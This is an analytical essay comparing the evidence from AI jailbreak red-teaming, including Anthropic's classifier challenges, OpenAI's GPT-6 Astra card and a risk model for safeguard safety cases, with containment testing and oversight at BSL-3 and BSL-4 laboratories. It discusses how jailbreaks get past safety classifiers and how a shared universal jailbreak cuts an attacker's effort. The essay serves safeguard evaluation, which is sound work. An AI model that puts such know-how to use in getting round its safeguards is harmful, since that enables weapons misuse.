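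If the rate were at the limit of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, someone who searched for 50 hours would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding one. A hundred such people would find five on average, and only one of them would have to post a jailbreak online for others to use it. To lower the limit to one per 10,000 hours, Anthropic would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a success.

The calculation also treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, which is doubtful if people learn as they go. The 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each on the best estimate of the total, or 16 if the total was 3,000 hours. In Anthropic's later public challenge, nobody succeeded in less than 33 hours. If the first system was similar, many of the hours came from people who stopped before they had a realistic chance of success. Suppose only 1,000 of the 3,000 hours came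 from participants who had already worked for 33 hours. The limit would then be three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours of experienced work, three times the headline figure.

Red-team results also carry over to real attacks only if future attackers resemble the testers. Anthropic chose its participants partly for their ethical judgement and capped what they could earn. A criminal group could pay more, and anyone attacking the system a year later will know techniques that no one in the exercise knew. More hours of testing by the same kind of people would not reduce the uncertainty about such attackers.

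### Four successes in public

For the public challenge, Anthropic set eight questions and used different classifiers, which it had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

People who had answered seven questions still needed at least three hours of active effort to answer the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic marker. A jailbreak that needs this much adjustment for each new question is much less useful to a novice than one that works immediately. Anthropic discusses these results as universal jailbreaks, but readers can't tell from a count of answered questions whether one method produced all eight answers.

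Four out of 339 is 1.2 per cent. If each of the 183 active participants in the first exercise had the same chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail is about 11 per cent, so the difference between no successes and four could be luck. The comparison is rough because one exercise counted people who got past one question and the other counted people who sent 15 queries.

To compare the exercises by hours, we would need the total time people spent on the public challenge, which Anthropic does not give in its safeguards report. The four people who succeeded spent about 200 hours in total, but we don't know how long the other 335 spent. The totals below are hypothetical.

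| Total hours in the challenge | Best estimate, successes per 1,000 hours | Upper limit at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The challenge would need a total of more than 9,000 hours to support the same limit as the first exercise, one success per 1,000 hours. If the total was 4,000 hours, the best estimate is one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the first exercise should have produced nearly five successes in its 4,720 hours, and the chance of none is below 1 per cent. The first system would then look clearly stronger, although luck could explain the difference when the results are compared by number of people. The better comparison depends on whether success comes from hours of searching or from a few unusually able people, and four successes are too few to tell.

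Anthropic argues that the successful jailbreaks also produced worse answers, writing that the unguarded model's scores were "consistently much higher". That holds for seven of the eight questions, on which the jailbroken answers scored 59 to 75 per cent of the unguarded average. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic also points out that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore reflect where people stopped, and a participant with a reason to continue might have scored higher.

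The virus-planning trial is more direct evidence, because it measured how useful one jailbreak was. But with eight people in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations, so the similar scores of the jailbreak and internet-only groups don't rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much as this one seemed to.

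### The system that Anthropic released

Neither exercise tested the classifiers that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4, as the company acknowledges. The released classifiers are smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to defeat. Attackers may also find it easier to get answers to their real questions than to the test questions. Few models had such classifiers in early 2025, so attackers had not yet practiced much against them.

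In the first study, the system that survived human red-teaming was too impractical to sell. After the exercise, the researchers built a more practical set of classifiers for chemical weapons. It refused over 95 per cent of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds missing from its training data, while the model alone refused 14 per cent. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computing. However, it was tested only against automated attacks, not by the human red-teamers.

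For the Opus 4 release, Anthropic compared the candidate system with an earlier one that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. It replayed bug bounty prompts that had drawn out at least half the unguarded model's detail. The earlier system blocked 93.1 per cent of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3 per cent, so about a quarter as many got through. In another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and blocked 99.7 per cent of them.

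This is good evidence that the release candidate was no weaker against attacks that Anthropic already knew about. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the bounty hunters wrote their prompts to defeat an early version, and people facing the new system would adapt to it. The 10,000 examples are also less varied than their number suggests. The score would not show a blind spot on a subject outside the 25 questions.

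The percentage of prompts blocked depends heavily on which prompts are tested. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of their participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16 per cent produced a passing answer. They suggest that many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. With both classifiers running, the share of prompts that produced a passing answer fell to 0.5 per cent. A developer could describe that as blocking 99.5 per cent of attacks, but about 84 per cent would have failed without any protection. Anthropic avoided this problem in the test behind its 98.3 per cent figure by first removing the attacks that didn't work.

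Even a fairly measured block rate describes single attempts, whereas the ASL-3 standard concerns persistent ones. If a 98.3 per cent block rate meant that each attack had an independent 1.7 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 40 different attacks would have about an even chance of at least one success. A determined person could therefore get an answer, though one answer is far from a universal jailbreak and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

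People also attacked the release candidate directly, through the bug bounty and other red teaming. They found several methods that extracted relevant information, most of it badly degraded, and Anthropic says it has effective fixes for all of them. It does not say how many people took part or how long they worked, so the evidence is least detailed for the system closest to the released one.

Anthropic has continued this kind of testing on later designs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank HackerOne for supporting their human red teaming, and the UK and US government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system. Adding up the hours spent on several versions would overstate how much testing any single version withstood.

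### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A laboratory can compare a leak with a limit in litres per second, but developers have no agreed number of red-team hours for judging a model safe enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks what developers should measure and what threshold corresponds to a given level of risk.

Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps. Their best participant got answers to six of ten questions, so they gave the attacker a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project needed ten detailed answers and a single gap ended it, the chance of completing it would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Their own version also allows for partial answers, and they call it illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, although their ten questions varied greatly.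 An attacker could also fill a gap from another source.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller method and applies it to a hypothetical developer. Red-teamers work through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they have got the model to answer after each hour. The resulting curve of success against effort is more informative than a count of the red-teamers who got every request answered. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test, since a ban would force them to stop. A second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamers' recorded time.

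The model that turns this curve into risk needs several inputs:

- the number of attempts that novices make each year, *a*, and the damage from a successful one, *D*;
- how long novices are willing to keep trying, as a distribution *f*(*t*);
- the chance of success after a time *t*, both without the AI and with an unguarded version;
- the number of requests a novice makes per day, *Q*;
- the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, *E*(*r*), which comes from the red team.

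Apart from the last, these come from experts' judgement, with help from tests of what the unguarded model can do. For each situation, the developer averages the chance of success over the time that novices will spend:

Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this first for a world without the AI, which gives the existing risk, and then for the unguarded model. To account for the safeguards, the developer stretches the unguarded model's curve over a longer time. A novice who needs *r* requests would finish in *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With them, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then. The output is the risk with the guarded model minus the existing risk.

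In an invented example, novices make ten attempts a year. With an unguarded model, their chance of success is zero for the first four weeks and then rises by one percentage point a week. The safeguards double the time everything takes.

| Weeks a novice will spend | Share of attempts | Chance without AI | Chance with unguarded model | Chance with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
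| 12 | 20% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| 24 | 10% | 2% | 20% | 8% |

The expected number of successes a year is 0.02 without AI, 0.50 with the unguarded model and 0.12 with the guarded one. The safeguards therefore cut the added risk from 0.48 successes a year to 0.10. The developer multiplies the remaining 0.10 by the damage per success and compares the result with its threshold.

Now suppose a novice can spend one week finding a universal jailbreak and then use the AI model freely. The three groups have 5, 11 and 23 weeks left, and the expected number of successes is 0.40. The added risk is 0.38, only about a fifth lower than with no safeguards. The public challenge's four skilled winners needed an average of 50 hours, which is close to one week. A novice would probably take longer, but one who finds a published jailbreak needs almost no time. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether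 the effort recurs with each request. The extra hours that participants needed for their last question suggest that some of it recurs.

The model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues write that some are false, but that developers can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which leaves out people who stop because they fear the police. Another is that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards, so it doesn't cover anyone who skips the questions that the safeguards block best. A third is that no attempt shorter than two weeks can succeed, which is similar to the premise in Anthropic's report that attackers need weeks of help.

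The remaining assumptions are that the number of attempts stays fixed and spreads evenly over the year, that attempts are independent, and that novices gain nothing from more than a set number of requests a day. Attempts would be less independent if a jailbreak were widely shared, because it would help everybody at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate that situation separately, with a jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold because novices still have to do the work, so a developer that always responds within a month would stay below it. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a month would be much too long for an attack that takes days.

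Members of the red team should be more competent than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for succeeding. The developer must not train the safeguards on the red team's queries, except through the patching that real users' attacks would also trigger. Otherwise the safeguards might learn to stop only these testers.

Clymer and colleagues call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but prefer it to having no model. That preference seems right for developers. Even if nobody believes the final number, the calculation shows that 50 hours of effort is a strong barrier to an impatient attacker but a weak one to somebody with six months to spare.

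### System cards in 2026

Developers now publish much of their safeguard evidence in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before releasing it. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's card from June 2026, describes classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Reporting a safeguard this way is helpful because it shows what remains available to the user. But a benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker could prevent the switch, so Anthropic also had internal and external red-teamers attack the cyber safeguards.

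Developers also have to keep false alarms down, which can make robustness results harder to interpret. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that later model's card, thezvi notes that the safety classifiers' trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42 to 5 per cent, with little change in measures of adversarial robustness. He hopes this is a real improvement, and it may be, if the classifiers now better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the robustness tests may not have covered the requests that the classifiers stopped blocking. Anthropic reports that it has since deployed Opus 5's chemical and biological protections on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it treats as having "CB-1" capabilities, the category for help with known types of weapon.

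OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a public summary of the company's internal safeguards report and gives unusually many figures. In one test, OpenAI switched off the production classifiers and gave the model a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI systems. Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the prompts in the high-risk biology category, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8 per cent. For cybersecurity, the figures were 91.5 and 59.0 per cent.

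The rise from 5.8 to 97.3 per cent partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. It selected ones designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models' low scores are expected. To avoid testing Astra only on familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking system that had not contributed to Astra's training. It also gives 95 per cent intervals, such as 88.4 to 94.4 for Astra's cyber score, and their width suggests a few hundred prompts in each category. These intervals show how much the score might change with another sample of similar prompts, but not how much it might change with a new kind of attack.

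OpenAI separately tests the model against persistent automated attackers that converse with it and adjust to its replies. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This measure is closer to what a safeguard standard requires than the percentage of blocked prompts is, because a single failure counts however many attacks the model resisted before it. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

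The results also depend on who writes the questions. On OpenAI's set of severe biology requests, Astra by itself gave a safe response 99.8 per cent of the time. In SecureBio's tests, a version with safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. The two groups probably drew the line between acceptable and dangerous help differently. SecureBio had also found with the earlier model that the answers which got through varied greatly in risk, so the 17.1 per cent of requests not refused is not a rate of dangerous answers.

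OpenAI also used automated attackers to search for new jailbreaks. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time, counting only the tested model's responses. These hours can't be combined with human hours in the rule of three, because a program that keeps repeating a poor idea can use as much computing time as one that explores widely. The search found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. On 1 September, two days before the card appeared, OpenAI announced that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. In the same post it said that a new wave of red teaming was under way.

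Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to produce behaviour that the policies prohibit while leaving the model's abilities largely intact, so the result does not rule out narrower or weaker jailbreaks. The outside testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's internal attackers could often see more, including the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which may be why they found jailbreaks when the outsiders did not. The outsiders may also have tested a version that OpenAI had already repaired. OpenAI does not report how many hours the outsiders worked, so readers cannot calculate even a rough limit like the one for Anthropic's first exercise.

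## How long a passing result stays valid

The outside testers of GPT-6 Astra and the technician who switches off a laboratory's exhaust fan both report on a system as it was on particular days. Their results can stop being true for three reasons:

- Parts wear out. A damper, the flap that controls air in a duct, starts to stick, or a pressure sensor drifts, although nobody has changed anything.
- Somebody alters the system by replacing a fan, reprogramming the controls or moving a wall.
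- The protection has to withstand something new, such as a more skilled attacker, even though the protection itself is as good as before.

An alteration has a date and a person responsible for it, so a rule can require a new test immediately afterwards. Wear has neither, so the usual approach is to repeat the test at fixed intervals. A new threat may develop entirely outside the laboratory or company, so someone has to look for it.

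A fixed interval often replaces a measurement that nobody can make. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to reassess a model's capabilities fully after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time for these techniques because it did not yet have a metric for estimating their effect more precisely.

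### Two clocks at BSL-3

Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification* (2014), laboratories that hold select agents repeat the eleven facility checks at least once a year. They simulate the fan and power failures before opening, and need to repeat these tests only if the air system has a major change or problem.

The program's examples of major changes are:

- replacing a supply or exhaust fan that serves the containment area;
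- replacing a valve or damper in the ducts;
- replacing or repairing the control wiring;
- changing the programming of the building automation system;
- altering the structure of the rooms;
- adding or removing a fume hood or safety cabinet that connects directly to the ducts.

Major problems include frequent breakdowns, air that flows the wrong way in normal conditions, alarms that don't work and ducted cabinets that malfunction. Another is failure of the interlock, which links the supply and exhaust fans so that neither keeps running without the other.

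The Federal Select Agent Program earlier said only that major changes to a laboratory's air system, or major problems with it, "may require" new failure tests. The program now has inspectors use a checklist, based on the sixth edition of the biosafety manual, to confirm that the laboratory verified the system after each major change and after resolving each major problem. Its policy still doesn't set a number of days for the repair or the new test.

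These rules deal well with alterations but poorly with wear. In the invented university laboratory described earlier, the room showed positive pressure for about two seconds when the exhaust fan failed, and no air escaped. Suppose that some years later a damper on the supply duct begins to stick and takes three seconds longer to close. Supply air would then keep entering for longer after the exhaust fan stops, and smoke might reach the corridor. The yearly checks would not reveal this, because in normal operation the damper stays open and the room draws air inwards. The gauge reading matches the smoke test, the alarms sound and the fan motors run smoothly, so the laboratory passes all eleven checks. If it opened in 2012 and has had no major change or problem since, it can still rely on failure tests that are 14 years old.

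The Federal Select Agent Program treats the eleven checks as the yearly minimum, but the fifth edition of the manual, on which it based its policy, could support a stricter rule. The manual requires a laboratory to verify its "design, operational parameters and procedures" before opening, and facilities "must be re-verified and documented at least annually". Read literally, this might mean repeating everything each year, including the failure tests.

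None of the program's examples concerns the organism. A laboratory that switches from one select agent to another does not have to repeat its fan-failure tests for that reason alone, because the pass rule is the same for both. The old result still correctly describes the air system. The risk assessment covers whether that system is enough for the new work.

### Yearly failure tests at BSL-4

BSL-4 laboratories have to stage the failures every year. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement for BSL-4 and ABSL-4 Laboratory Verification* (2023), the program published a draft of the policy in January 2022 and the final version in February 2023, more than eleven years after its BSL-3 policy took effect.

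| | BSL-3 | BSL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and power failure tests | Before opening, and after major changes or problems | The same, and every year |
| Fan failures to stage | Exhaust | Supply and exhaust |
| Laboratory without a spare fan or generator | May pass if the air becomes static | No such option in the listed tests |
| Repairing a fan without replacing it | Not among the examples of major changes | Counts as a major change |
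| Pressure gauges | Yearly comparison with observed airflow; calibration recommended | Yearly recalibration |
| Decontamination systems | Yearly confirmation that they work | The same, with a yearly test using live organisms or spores |
| Interlocks between supply and exhaust | Failure tests after an interlock fails | Routine testing |

The BSL-4 list of major changes also includes any event that compromises the containment envelope, the sealed boundary around the laboratory. The program's BSL-4 inspection checklist separates yearly checks from work that must continue throughout the year, such as looking for cracks and maintaining the fans.

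The program said it wanted a BSL-4 policy to set out its expectations clearly and link them to the sixth edition of the manual. That does not explain why BSL-4 laboratories should test every year when BSL-3 laboratories need not. The most likely reason is that an escape from BSL-4 could be much worse. But how fast a fan wears out doesn't depend on how deadly the organism in the room is. If wear justifies yearly tests at BSL-4, it produces the same kinds of hidden fault at BSL-3, so the case for testing BSL-3 laboratories less often has to rest on the smaller consequences of an escape and the cost of testing.

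### Should BSL-3 laboratories test every year?

The University of California requires yearly validation of all its high-containment laboratories, including those without select agents, because equipment ages. The validation includes the fan and power failure tests, although staff may simulate the power failure.

The yearly work is expensive, and the university generally takes a laboratory out of operation for it. Before engineers come in, staff secure the infectious material, sterilise the waste and decontaminate the room, sometimes with gas or vapour. The university expects each campus to arrange long-term funding, and a campus cannot give lack of money as the main reason for an exception. The university allows a temporary delay if the local oversight group reviews the proposal.

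The tests themselves also carry some risk. Switching fans off and on puts pressure on ceilings and ducts, as the collapse at the University of South Alabama showed. But if a planned test is likely to damage a laboratory, a real power cut probably would too, and it is better to find out while the pathogens are locked away.

A stronger argument against yearly tests is that the air system is only a secondary barrier. A laboratory with limited money might protect people better by training staff or replacing old cabinets.

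How much yearly tests achieve depends on how often hidden faults develop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a laboratory has a 5 per cent chance each year of developing a fault that would make it fail, and that nothing but a failure test would reveal it. After ten years without a test, the chance that the fault is present is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40 per cent

If a system has about a 5 per cent chance of developing a fault each year, and the laboratory tests and repairs it yearly, the chance that it is faulty on a typical day is about 2.5 per cent, because a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average. If the yearly chance of a fault is 0.1 per cent instead, the chance that the system is faulty after ten years without a test is about 1 per cent, and yearly tests would be hard to justify.

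The University of California is well placed to measure the real rate because its system-wide committee oversees yearly reviews that include each campus's verification reports. The committee could count how many laboratories passed their failure tests one year and failed them the next with no major change in between. A rate of several per cent would be a good reason for the federal program to adopt yearly tests at BSL-3.

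Until somebody publishes such a count, yearly tests seem worthwhile for laboratories that already shut down every year for maintenance, since the extra cost is fairly small. Other laboratories could make better use of real breakdowns. The Federal Select Agent Program says that automation records from failures and drills may be evidence of how the system performs. A power cut in which the system recorded the pressure every second provides nearly the same evidence as a planned failure test at no extra cost, although nobody will have used smoke to check the airflow at the door.

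### What the rules would have caught

The puff of air at CDC's Building 18 in Atlanta came in February 2012, six months after the BSL-3 policy took effect. The yearly checks include watching the direction of airflow, but someone who watches for a few minutes with the door closed could easily miss a puff that appears only as the door moves. The episode fits the trigger for reversed airflow in normal conditions, which is useful only if people watch for reversals between tests and report them. An inspector noticed and reported this one, but a single puff cannot show whether a more recent failure test would have found a fault.

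The drains at Pirbright in England had been leaking for a long time before the 2007 foot-and-mouth release. US rules did not apply there, and the checks they require might not have found the leak. The federal BSL-3 list requires a yearly check that liquid waste systems are operating correctly. A technician could confirm that the treatment tank always reached the right temperature without learning that contaminated water was leaking from a pipe leading to it. Repeating that check every month would not help, because finding the leak would require a different check, such as a pressure test or camera inspection of the pipes. The yearly checks in the BSL-4 policy include the alarms that detect leaks in decontamination systems, but an alarm at the tank might not detect a leak in a buried pipe.

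Problems with waste decontamination also stopped work at the US Army's Fort Detrick institute in 2019. The most demanding tests in the federal policy are about air, so a laboratory could do well on them while a problem developed in its waste systems.

The best evidence for routine failure tests comes from the laboratory that Tiffini Lovelace described, where a faulty pressure sensor left the supply fans blowing after the exhaust had slowed. Yearly calibration, which is compulsory only at BSL-4, might have found a drifting sensor, but it would not help with one that failed suddenly a week after calibration. Testing the interlock could have shown in advance whether the supply fans would stop when the exhaust slowed, whatever the cause. Under the BSL-3 policy, a laboratory must repeat the failure tests after its interlock fails, when the ceiling may already have moved.

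### Anthropic's rules in 2025

Anthropic's rules for its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 also combined a calendar with triggers. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to revisit the safeguards and approve them again at least once a year, to confirm that they were still suitable and properly implemented. In its safeguards report, Anthropic repeated the yearly commitment and added two more:

- If the company learned of a meaningful change that could materially weaken the report's argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days".
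- The officer would go through the same factors before the company released a new model, put an existing model into a new kind of product, or offered a new form of access that might make the safeguards harder to enforce.

The company gave fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further, as an example of such access. This is a good trigger because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards. In its policy, Anthropic warned that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass red-team tests if untrusted people could fine-tune it without moderation.

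Anthropic's factors to watch included how many people might attempt an attack, how long they would need access to the model, whether the safeguards worked equally well across products, and whether jailbreaks were worth more on the black market than the bounty paid. Unlike the federal laboratory triggers, this list covered changes in the threat as well as in the company's own system. Anthropic also set a deadline for corrective action, whereas the federal BSL-3 policy has none.

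The 30 days would begin only when the company learned of the change, so they would not begin while a jailbreak stayed private, even if that lasted six months. Anthropic listed possible responses for the end of that period, including larger bounties and extra classifiers that examine the model's internal workings, but described them as examples "rather than commitments".

Whether 30 days is fast enough depends on what has changed. Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than about 37 to 73 days a year. One that lasted 30 days would account for 41 to 82 per cent of those days. The company said it could often repair an ordinary jailbreak within ten days, so the 30-day rule was probably meant for deeper problems. But if the company learned that a novice needed the model for only one weekend, 30 days would be far too long to leave the safeguards unchanged.

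### What version 3.0 kept

The operative text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes yearly re-approval of the safeguards, a 30-day limit for corrective action, or a general review before a new model or product. Anthropic does not say there whether the promises in the 2025 safeguards report still apply.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic approved the ASL-3 safeguards. The company therefore replaced the yearly re-approval rule about three months before the first re-approval was due in May. It may have carried out a similar review anyway, since it published its first Risk Report in February.

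Anthropic now produces Risk Reports every three to six months, so it reviews its safeguards more often than it promised to in 2025. Each report must describe the safeguards and discuss how effective they are, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve it. But the reviewers consider more broadly whether the benefits justify the remaining risks and whether Anthropic believes it is meeting the relevant safety recommendations. A yearly decision on whether the safeguards still satisfied a named standard would have been easier for an outsider to check.

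The 2025 deadline of 30 days was for acting on a risk. Now, once Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk analysis.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three-to-six-month interval between reports. It also gives each report a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The latest full account of the safeguards could therefore be about seven months old just before the next report appears.

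The triggers have changed as well. The comparison below pairs events in a laboratory with their nearest equivalents at Anthropic.

| Event in a laboratory | Nearest AI equivalent | 2025 rules | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fan | A new model behind the same classifiers | Review before release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
| An altered room | A new product or fine-tuning access | Review before release | No specific trigger |
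| Reprogrammed controls | Retrained or retuned classifiers | Action within 30 days if the change materially weakens the argument | Noteworthy changes described in a later Risk Report |
| Air seen flowing outwards | A public universal jailbreak | The same 30-day rule | Continual assessment, with no deadline for action |

The gap for new products matters most. A company can put an existing model, no more capable than before, into a product where the classifiers receive less of the conversation or where a customer can change the model's behaviour. The 2025 rule required the officer to consider this beforehand. Under the 2026 policy, the company may well still do so, but the public rules require only a description some months later.

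In 2025 Anthropic also promised to run exercises for emergencies such as severe jailbreaks and stolen model weights. These exercises were the closest thing in its policy to a laboratory switching off a fan on purpose to test containment, but they are missing from the governance commitments in version 3.0. The new safety roadmaps include goals for testing and improving safeguards. However, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic does not consider these goals hard commitments, even though it says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

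### Intervals for attackers who adapt

A red-team result can stop being a good guide to a model's safety the day after the model passes, even if the company has changed nothing, because someone can post a working jailbreak online. Jailbreakers search for weaknesses and share what they find. Air leaks through a laboratory wall without any such search, and a leak in one laboratory does not help air escape from another.

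A yearly check would be nearly useless against this if it were the only one. Suppose effective public jailbreaks were available on half of all days, far more than Anthropic forecast. A company that searched on one day a year would have an even chance of finding nothing. Four searches, spaced months apart, would still all come up empty about 6 per cent of the time. If jailbreaks were available on one day in five, the top of the forecast range, the figure for four searches would be:

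0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent

Occasional searches therefore cannot reliably distinguish a system that meets the forecast from one that does not. The company needs to search continuously, which Anthropic's bounty, outside monitoring and slower classifiers are designed to do. The yearly review in Anthropic's 2025 rules was instead meant to check whether the whole argument still made sense.

A year is less absurd for that purpose, but still long. Some parts of the argument, such as the physical difficulty of making a weapon, probably change slowly, but others can change with every model. By February 2026, less than nine months after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic (2026) had published system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The claim that attackers need weeks of access could become false the day the company releases a more capable model. The review before each new model was therefore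 a more important safeguard than the yearly deadline.

Shortening every interval could make the reviews worse. In 2023 Anthropic committed to evaluating its models' capabilities every three months, and in one case it finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work and left teams less time to improve their methods. Thorough reviews of safeguards could suffer in the same way, since a company that has to rewrite its whole argument every month will probably start copying the previous month's.

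Different parts of the evidence should stay valid for different lengths of time. Searches for public jailbreaks should run continuously. A developer should repeat its automated attack tests whenever it retrains or retunes a classifier, without first having to judge whether the change was material, just as a laboratory repeats its failure tests after reprogramming the fans. New models and new kinds of access should trigger a human review before release. With these checks in place, the full argument can go several months between reviews.

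The tests also have to keep up with attackers. Anthropic now plans to maintain classifiers "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This minimum is useful because it keeps the company from quietly weakening them. But classifiers that resist the attacks of early 2025 just as well as before may be much easier to break with the techniques of late 2026. To find out, the company would have to test its current classifiers against current attacks and compare the result with a fixed limit. Reporting only that they do better than the old ones would not be enough, because both may have become inadequate.

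## Who does the checking

When Anthropic checks that its current classifiers are at least as robust as its first ones, its own staff choose the comparison, carry it out and decide whether the result is good enough. A BSL-3 laboratory that holds select agents has to share that work with a regulator. Four roles are involved in any check of this kind:

- somebody writes the criterion;
- somebody runs the test;
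- somebody judges whether the result meets the criterion;
- somebody can stop the work if it does not.

Having an outsider in one role doesn't make up for having insiders in the others. Suppose a university hires an independent engineer to test a laboratory's containment by switching off the exhaust fan, but the university's own managers decide whether smoke in the corridor matters. The engineer's independence then protects the measurement but not the managers' judgment of it.

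### Laboratories that hold select agents

CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. They wrote the pass rule for the fan and power failure tests and had also put parts of the advisory biosafety manual into their inspection checklists as requirements, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

The laboratory arranges the tests. For the first verification of the air system, the Federal Select Agent Program asks for "someone with experience and expertise" with that system. This could be someone from an outside commissioning firm or the engineer who maintains the university's fans, because the policy doesn't mention a licence or independence. The laboratory also performs and documents the eleven yearly checks. Federal staff judge the results by reading the documents and inspecting the site. They can suspend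 or revoke a laboratory's registration, without which it generally cannot keep the organisms.

Inspectors depend heavily on what a laboratory tells them, as a case at Texas A&M University showed. In February 2006 a worker there caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a flu-like and sometimes severe illness, while cleaning a chamber used to spray it into the air. Federal inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and did not notice the infection, which the worker did not yet know she had. Doctors identified it in April. The university should have reported it to the federal inspection programme but did not, and about a year passed before an independent watchdog group discovered the lapse in documents obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. The university had also never told the programme that it was spraying *Brucella*, so the inspectors had no reason to check whether staff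 had trained for it.

The regulator had required laboratories to report exposures without defining the word clearly enough, and the university went on to adopt a criterion that gave it less to report. Several workers had raised levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, which can be a sign of exposure. University officials told GAO that, in their opinion, an exposure had occurred only if the person developed symptoms, and they stopped reporting cases that involved antibodies alone. Federal officials disagreed and published guidance in January 2008.

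### Laboratories outside the programme

Many BSL-3 laboratories may never deal with these inspectors, because registration depends on which organisms a laboratory holds. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis, for example, is not a select agent. Some owners also build to BSL-3 for future work but run the room at BSL-2 for now. CDC officials told GAO that 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories were on their register in 2008, up from 415 in 2004, but they did not know how many others existed.

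They were more confident about BSL-4, because they thought nobody would pay for such a laboratory without intending to use the organisms that need it. GAO pointed out that even this was not certain, since the law would not require a new BSL-4 laboratory to register if its owner commissioned it with harmless substitutes and did all its diagnostic work without live agents.

For an unregistered laboratory, most of the four roles fall to the owner. NIH's guidelines fill part of the gap by requiring any institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA work to have a biosafety committee review that work, but the committee belongs to the institution. Some owners, such as the University of California, require yearly validation of their own laboratories anyway. A less careful owner could skip the fan-failure tests, and there is no single federal certifier to catch the omission.

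GAO's main criticism in 2009 was that no agency was responsible for tracking all the high-containment laboratories or assessing the total risk from building more. It also noted that oversight of registered laboratories relied partly on self-monitoring. It recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single body to assess how many laboratories the country needed and what oversight they required, and to develop national standards for designing, building, commissioning and running them, including long-term maintenance. A national commissioning standard would have given a federal certifier criteria to apply, though GAO did not quite call for such a certifier.

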